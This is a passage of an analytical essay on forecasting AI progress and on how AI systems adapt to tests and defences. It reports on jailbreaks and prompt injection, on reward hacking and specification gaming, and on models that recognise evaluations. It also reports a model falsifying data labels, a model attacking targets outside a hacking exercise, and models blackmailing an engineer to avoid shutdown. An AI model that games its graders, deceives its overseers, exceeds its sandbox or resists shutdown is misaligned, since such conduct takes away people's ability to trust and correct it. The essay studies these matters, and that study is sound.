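The 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon barely changed. A curve through two points is crude, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the company's fuller figures and gets a similar 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, and nine minutes for Google. Whether AI is improving quickly at real research therefore depends partly on how reliable it has to be. Someone who can check the work and discard the failures gains much more than someone who needs it to be right nearly every time.

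Naam calculates that benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon are 33 times too long for work at OpenAI and 41 times too long for work at Google. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by timing people who are new to a project, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full factor of ten would still leave the estimates three or four times too long. Some of the rest may come from unclear instructions and faulty tools, which can spoil a ten-minute task as easily as a long one. Results also vary with the type of work, as OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but only 25% of those that involved writing the software to run a model.

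AI's effects on the world can also outrun forecasts. The three AI companies' combined revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, and even this unusually bullish group of forecasters expected only about half the final figure. They had started from a slightly outdated total, but even with the correct one, the growth of two to three times a year that many of them assumed would have given at most $19 billion. Revenue doesn't fit the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's past claim that models were getting more impressive as fast as the optimists predicted, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics predicted.

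It is harder to say how much AI has sped up AI research. According to Naam, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's own index of AI capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, but Anthropic required METR to redact some of the strongest evidence from its report. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

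## Do the lessons apply to advanced AI?

The history of resistant weeds and jammed shells matters only where something changes in response to a measure against it. It isn't needed to explain why AI improves faster when spending grows. Whether the lessons apply depends on what a forecaster may want to know: how capable AI will become, how people will misuse it, or whether AI systems will themselves adapt to the tests and training that developers use to make them safe.

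In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) also separate misuse, in which a person intends the harm, from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something its developers didn't want. They warn that many real risks combine the two. The two are still worth forecasting separately because they require different evidence.

### Progress without an opponent

Companies make AI more capable by using more computing power, more data and better methods. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, report that training the largest models now takes more than ten billion times as much computing as it did in 2010, a doubling about every six months for 16 years. For most of that time hardly anyone was trying to prevent this growth. The benchmarks that recorded the results were not defences, because a mathematics problem, for example, doesn't get harder when a model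 solves a similar one.

Two causes of earlier forecasting errors also apply to AI. Computing power has grown exponentially, and people underestimate exponential growth when they guess by intuition. New methods can also invalidate a careful estimate, as the quadratic sieve did to Rivest's estimate of 40 quadrillion years. But neither cause involves an adversary. SARS-CoV-2 evaded antibodies sooner than many virologists expected, but that is no reason to raise a forecast of next year's score on a programming benchmark. Pruet and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, say that past trends in AI are often unreliable predictors. Progress can turn out faster or slower than a trend suggests.

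One exception is that Chinese developers wrote more efficient software partly because of American chip controls, which is adaptation to a countermeasure. Another is that benchmarks attract effort once companies advertise their scores. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often stop separating the best models within two years of release, because those models all score near the maximum. Questions from widely used benchmarks have also leaked into training data. Scores on a well-known benchmark may therefore rise faster than the ability it was supposed to measure.

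### People who misuse AI

People who use AI for fraud, hacking or making weapons are adversaries in the ordinary sense. They pick targets, copy what works and change their methods when a defence stops them. The history of spam, malware and terrorism applies to them directly. Cases where people overestimated an adversary, such as Aum Shinrikyo, which had trouble growing bacteria, are as relevant as cases where they underestimated one, such as the torpedoes at Pearl Harbor.

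The AI model itself is now often part of the defence. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and attackers write *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around the refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes a test with a fixed set of jailbreaks. Automated attackers had written them to defeat earlier models, so those models did worse than the new one. A good score on such a set shows only that a model can withstand old attacks, as was true of the first scores of the image-classifier defences. OpenAI therefore also used attackers that read each answer and adjusted their next attempt. The model passed only if none of its answers in a series of attempts gave harmful help.

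The number of attempts can matter as much as their quality. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, measured *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks succeeded at least once 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent and every scenario equally vulnerable, 150 attempts would succeed against Astra

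$$1-(1-0.085)^{10}\approx 59\%$$

of the time. The real figure would be lower if a few weak scenarios accounted for most of the successes, but higher if attackers learned from their failures.

A defence can also weaken without any effort by attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that resistance to jailbreaks had fallen in GPT-6.2, released in November, and that OpenAI changed what the models would refuse. A developer who assumed that each new model would be at least as hard to misuse as the last would have missed this.

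Access restrictions may not last long either. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that OpenAI put GPT-6.2 on general sale two weeks after limiting a model with comparable hacking abilities to approved security teams. It advises banks to assume that attackers have the same tools as their defenders. That advice goes a little too far, because OpenAI planned to restrict the version that refuses fewer hacking requests to a small approved group. But anyone who expected the original restriction to keep such abilities off the market would have been wrong within two weeks.

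### What training selects

AI systems can also adapt without a human adversary. In *reinforcement learning*, a developer has a model attempt a task many times. A grader, usually a program or another model, scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more common, whether or not the developer wanted them. This is a form of selection pressure, and it doesn't require the model to intend anything.

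Suppose a task is so hard that only 0.01% of attempts truly solve it, while another 0.1% merely fool the grader. The share of rewarded attempts that are false is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.01}\approx 91\%$$

Training would mostly teach the model to fool the grader. But a developer who checked the grader on a random sample of attempts would find it 99.9% accurate, because nearly all attempts fail and the grader correctly rejects them.

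A better grader helps, and a simple calculation shows how much. Let *c* be the share of false solutions that the grader rejects, and assume that each kind of attempt spreads in proportion to how often it earns a reward. After an amount of training *t*, the ratio of false solutions to real ones is

$$\frac{\text{false}}{\text{real}}=10\,e^{-ct}$$

This has the same form as the equation for drug-resistant HIV.

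| False solutions the grader rejects | False share of rewarded attempts at the start | Highest share of all attempts that are false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91%, permanently |
| 10% | 90% | 74%, until real solutions overtake them |
| 50% | 83% | 5% |

A grader that rejects half of the false solutions still rewards mostly false ones at the start. But real solutions then spread faster and overtake the false ones when each makes up only about 1% of attempts. A grader that rejects only a tenth of the false solutions leaves them in the majority for much of training.

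The last row is too optimistic if the grader consistently misses some false solutions. Suppose one in 100 false solutions uses a trick that the grader never detects. That trick starts out a tenth as common as real solutions and spreads just as fast, so about 9% of attempts end up using it, even if the grader rejects more of the other false solutions. The calculation also leaves out tricks that appear only later in training, the equivalent of new mutations. But real training is less mechanical than this, and a model that learns to solve one task properly may carry the habit over to others.

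*Specification gaming* means scoring well on a stated measure without doing what its designer wanted. Researchers knew about it long before today's language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, collects cases from digital evolution, in which programs or simulated creatures vary and the highest scorers reproduce. In one case, a researcher rewarded simulated creatures for speed, hoping they would learn to walk, but some evolved into tall towers that fell over. In another, a system for repairing software had to fix a sorting program, and the test checked only whether the output was in order. The "repaired" program passed by returning an empty list.

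Charles Ofria's experiment is closer to the problem of testing AI. He wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates levelled off and then rose again. The organisms had no understanding of what a test was, but they had evolved not to reproduce when they received the test environment's inputs. Ofria made the test inputs match the normal ones, but the organisms then evolved to use the behaviour that sped up their reproduction only some of the time, so some still passed the test. He solved the problem by measuring how fast they reproduced in the main population.

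These stories show that selection can produce specification gaming without any planning. Lehman and colleagues gathered them because they were surprising, so the collection isn't evidence of how often specification gaming happens.

### Models that recognise tests

Language models can describe their situation, and some say when they think someone is testing them. Recognizing a test is called *evaluation awareness*. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often noticed when it was being tested. The model told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

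Later models notice more often that they are being tested, at least in the results that developers have reported. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of effort. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. The GPT-6.2 system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of evaluation awareness, while scoring about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. thezvi concludes that future versions will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. That extrapolates from very few models, though the direction is clear.

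How much this distorts the results depends on what a model does differently when it recognises a test. In a bad case, it behaves perfectly whenever it does so and misbehaves at a rate *m* otherwise. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, the measured rate is

$$(1-a)\,m$$

At Apollo's 50.6% recognition rate, the true rate would be about twice the measured rate, and at 95% it would be 20 times the measured rate. An increase in recognition from 90% to 95% would halve the measured rate even if the model had not improved.

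This helps interpret one of Apollo's results. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Astra were really as prone to falsifying labels as Sol, it would have had to recognise the test and behave well in about 99.5% of runs to score so low, which is far more often than it mentions being tested. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo, which had only three days, did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence that Astra was well aligned.

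Recognising a test might also make a model look worse. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises that seemed to offer access to the internet. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the result would be weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. The institute had not yet established whether this was the case.

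OpenAI tried to make its own test look more like normal work. To forecast how Astra would behave when employees used it, OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks that employees had given to coding agents and had Astra and Sol each redo the final step in a simulated workspace. A monitoring system flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. References to being tested appeared in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic. After OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's run contained such a reference, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

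So Astra's better result in this test isn't explained by any awareness of being tested that it mentioned, though awareness it didn't mention could still explain it. The tasks also came from OpenAI's own staff, who may not work like other customers. OpenAI compares a test in which a model reasons about how its work will be graded to one whose questions have leaked into training. The score may be accurate, but it is poor evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Some recent models have also become better at avoiding oversight when researchers ask them to, which is another reason not to rely on a single kind of test.

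### Training that works only on the test

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes misbehaved in fictional scenarios that gave them the opportunity, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to stop this. It first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in the tests, but this cut the model's average rate of misbehaviour on three tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons cut the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as many of them cut it to about 1%.

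But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Anthropic used such cases to train two of its released models, including Sonnet 4.5, whose blackmail rate was close to zero. In situations far from its training, however, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Anyone who looked only at the blackmail score would have thought the problem was solved. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.

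Kutasov and colleagues got better generalisation by training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas. This took a 28th as much material as the largest set of test-like cases and improved the test results about as much, even though none of the material showed an AI facing temptation. The model also did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

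In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about that statement and on stories of AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of training on such documents persisted after later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment training can adopt different values if they were first trained on documents describing different intended values. Rewarding the same behaviour therefore does not fully determine what a model learns.

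Kutasov and colleagues also investigated why Claude had blackmailed people and concluded that the main cause was a gap in its safety training. That training had consisted mostly of conversations and had not covered an AI acting on its own with software tools. In the unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, probably including science fiction. If so, the blackmail was not an adaptation, because no one had rewarded it and it did not arise in response to a defence. A forecaster who counts every case of AI misbehaviour as adaptation will overestimate how much adaptation there is.

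These successes have limits. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to game its rewards if the training tasks encourage it. They also can't rule out scenarios in which Claude would take harmful actions that their tests don't detect.

### Arguments that the lessons transfer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, argues that its designers need what computer security experts call a security mindset. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), he distinguishes this from guarding against every attack one can think of. A worried engineer might encrypt the file that holds a website's passwords. A better one stores only scrambled versions that can't easily be turned back into passwords, which removes the need to assume that nobody will steal both the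 file and its key. Yudkowsky thinks a powerful AI system will search so widely for ways to reach its goals that it will find situations its designers never imagined, where a design that relies on many assumptions will fail.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope replied in 2023 that computer security is hard because an intelligent attacker is looking for flaws, whereas developers don't have to create an AI that is trying to defeat them. This is a good objection to treating every AI system as a hostile agent, but defences can also fail without one. In the earlier calculation, false solutions took over even though nobody was trying to defeat the grader. However, the same calculation suggests that an imperfect defence can sometimes work, since a grader that rejected half of the known false solutions kept them rare without having to be proven secure.

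Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, goes further and sees a substantial risk that AI systems will take control from people. He worries partly that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, which teaches them to exploit the grading.

The evidence for the first part of this argument is good. For gamed tests to lead to a takeover, the models would also need to be capable enough, pursue aims that conflict with human control across many situations, and get past whatever people did to stop them. Kutasov and colleagues say that in May 2026 models were not yet capable enough for failures like blackmail to pose catastrophic risks. Christiano could reply that waiting for evidence of every step would mean waiting until it was too late. That is a reason to prepare, but it doesn't show that a takeover is likely.

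### Arguments that they don't

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world more slowly than its test scores suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations need years to adopt a new technology, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that defenders adapt. Software companies can use AI to find flaws before attackers do, and email filters can block a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it.

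Pruet and colleagues heard similar views from national security experts. Richard Danzig, who had led the study of Aum Shinrikyo, compared an armed force that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. But criminals don't need a procurement office's approval, so attackers may adopt AI sooner than the organisations they attack. This seems to have happened in autumn 2026, when automated attacks rose sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that ordinary precautions still worked against these attacks. Their argument is strongest for misuse and for AI's effects on the economy. It has little bearing on whether models learn to game their training, which can happen before any customer adopts the models.

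Others expect progress to take longer. The researcher Ege Erdil, for example, has argued that full automation of work is decades away, and doubts that AI progress will suddenly speed up because AI is improving itself. A longer timeline would help only if developers used the time well. They would have more time to find out which kinds of training generalise, but also more rounds in which to train against their own tests.

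Another objection is that developers have advantages over their models that no general had over an enemy. They can copy a model, run it thousands of times, look inside it and retrain it. OpenAI could give two models the same 54,218 tasks, whereas American analysts could not rerun Soviet history with a different leader. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to investigate without telling them what it was. Three teams found it. The fourth had less access to the model and its training data, so inspection seems to help.

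The exercise is encouraging, but the teams knew they were taking part in an audit, and the company had planted the objective itself. The ability to retrain a model does not settle the question either, because retraining is another round of selection. If developers keep changing a model until it passes a test, the model may be safer or may only do well on that test. They can tell the difference if they keep other tests out of the training, as Kutasov and colleagues did. Analysts studying a rival state can rarely do this, which is a reason to expect fewer surprises from AI systems than from governments, provided that developers run the separate tests.

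The comparison with evolution is also loose. Weeds vary at random and the survivors reproduce, but AI training computes which adjustments to a model would raise its score and makes them directly. Developers choose the data, the tasks and the grader, and can stop training at any time. A released model doesn't reproduce on its own. Pope argued in another essay in 2023 that, because of these differences, we can learn little from human evolution about how AI training will turn out.

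This is right about the details. Putting the number of training attempts into the formula for HIV's mutation supply would not give a meaningful date, because a model's attempts are not independent copying errors. But specification gaming requires only selection for an imperfect measure, and reinforcement learning involves exactly that. The comparison supports predicting that some gaming will occur, but it gives almost no help in predicting how much will occur, how soon, or how harmful it will be.

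### What forecasters could do differently

Forecasters could start by widening their ranges. If someone's 80% ranges have contained only half of the outcomes, and the errors roughly follow a bell curve, the ranges should be about 1.9 times as wide. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the widening applies on a logarithmic scale, so a range of 10 to 40 hours around a median of 20 becomes about 5 to 75 hours.

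Past forecasts of AI benchmarks missed often enough to justify wider ranges. If the misses are nearly all on one side, the forecaster should also move the median. There is some evidence that training can improve forecasts. In four years of tournaments on world events, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training made volunteers 6–11% more accurate. But that training covered much more than the width of ranges, and none of this evidence shows that wider ranges lead to better decisions about AI.

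Officials could also set thresholds for action with a margin. Suppose they think a model would be dangerous once it reached a 50% time horizon of 40 hours. They need six months to prepare safeguards, and they test models every three months, so they have to act up to nine months early. If the horizon doubles every *T* months, they should begin when it reaches

$$40\times2^{-9/T}\ \text{hours}$$

That is about 15 hours at the long-run pace of one doubling every 196 days, and about nine hours at the faster pace since 2023. Measurements of long horizons are uncertain, so the margin should be larger still.

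Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers of this general kind. Their examples include AI completing, without help, software projects that take several weeks, and AI systems largely automating more than half of AI research. These are observable, but a government that began to prepare only at the second might have very little time left. The best evidence for leaving a margin comes from cryptography, where it protected users who had retired 1024-bit keys before the attacks of 2026. But code-breaking has a long public record, and officials setting a threshold for AI have much less evidence to use. They also have to consider the drawbacks of acting too early, which were fairly minor for longer keys but could be serious for a ban on a useful model.

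Retesting after each defence has the most direct evidence. Attacks designed for particular image-classifier defences broke most of them, and in separate audits Kutasov and colleagues found a problem that no longer showed up on the original test. The new test should differ from whatever the developer trained on. Sarma and colleagues suggest keeping some tests under strict access controls and replacing others every month. OpenAI built two of its tests of GPT-6 Astra after it had finished training the model. In one of them, Astra tried to get around a warning or restriction in 19% of runs, down from 64% for Sol. Developers should also retest when they change the model, even if attackers have done nothing new.

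Finally, researchers could record how long each defence lasts, including defences that still work. Entomologists do this for Bt crops. A list of only the failures would have made pests seem to adapt much faster than they do.

Nobody has yet shown that such a record would improve forecasts about AI. To test this, forecasters would have to write down, before each new defence is released, how long they expect it to last. They could start checking these forecasts within months, because some jailbreak defences fail quickly.
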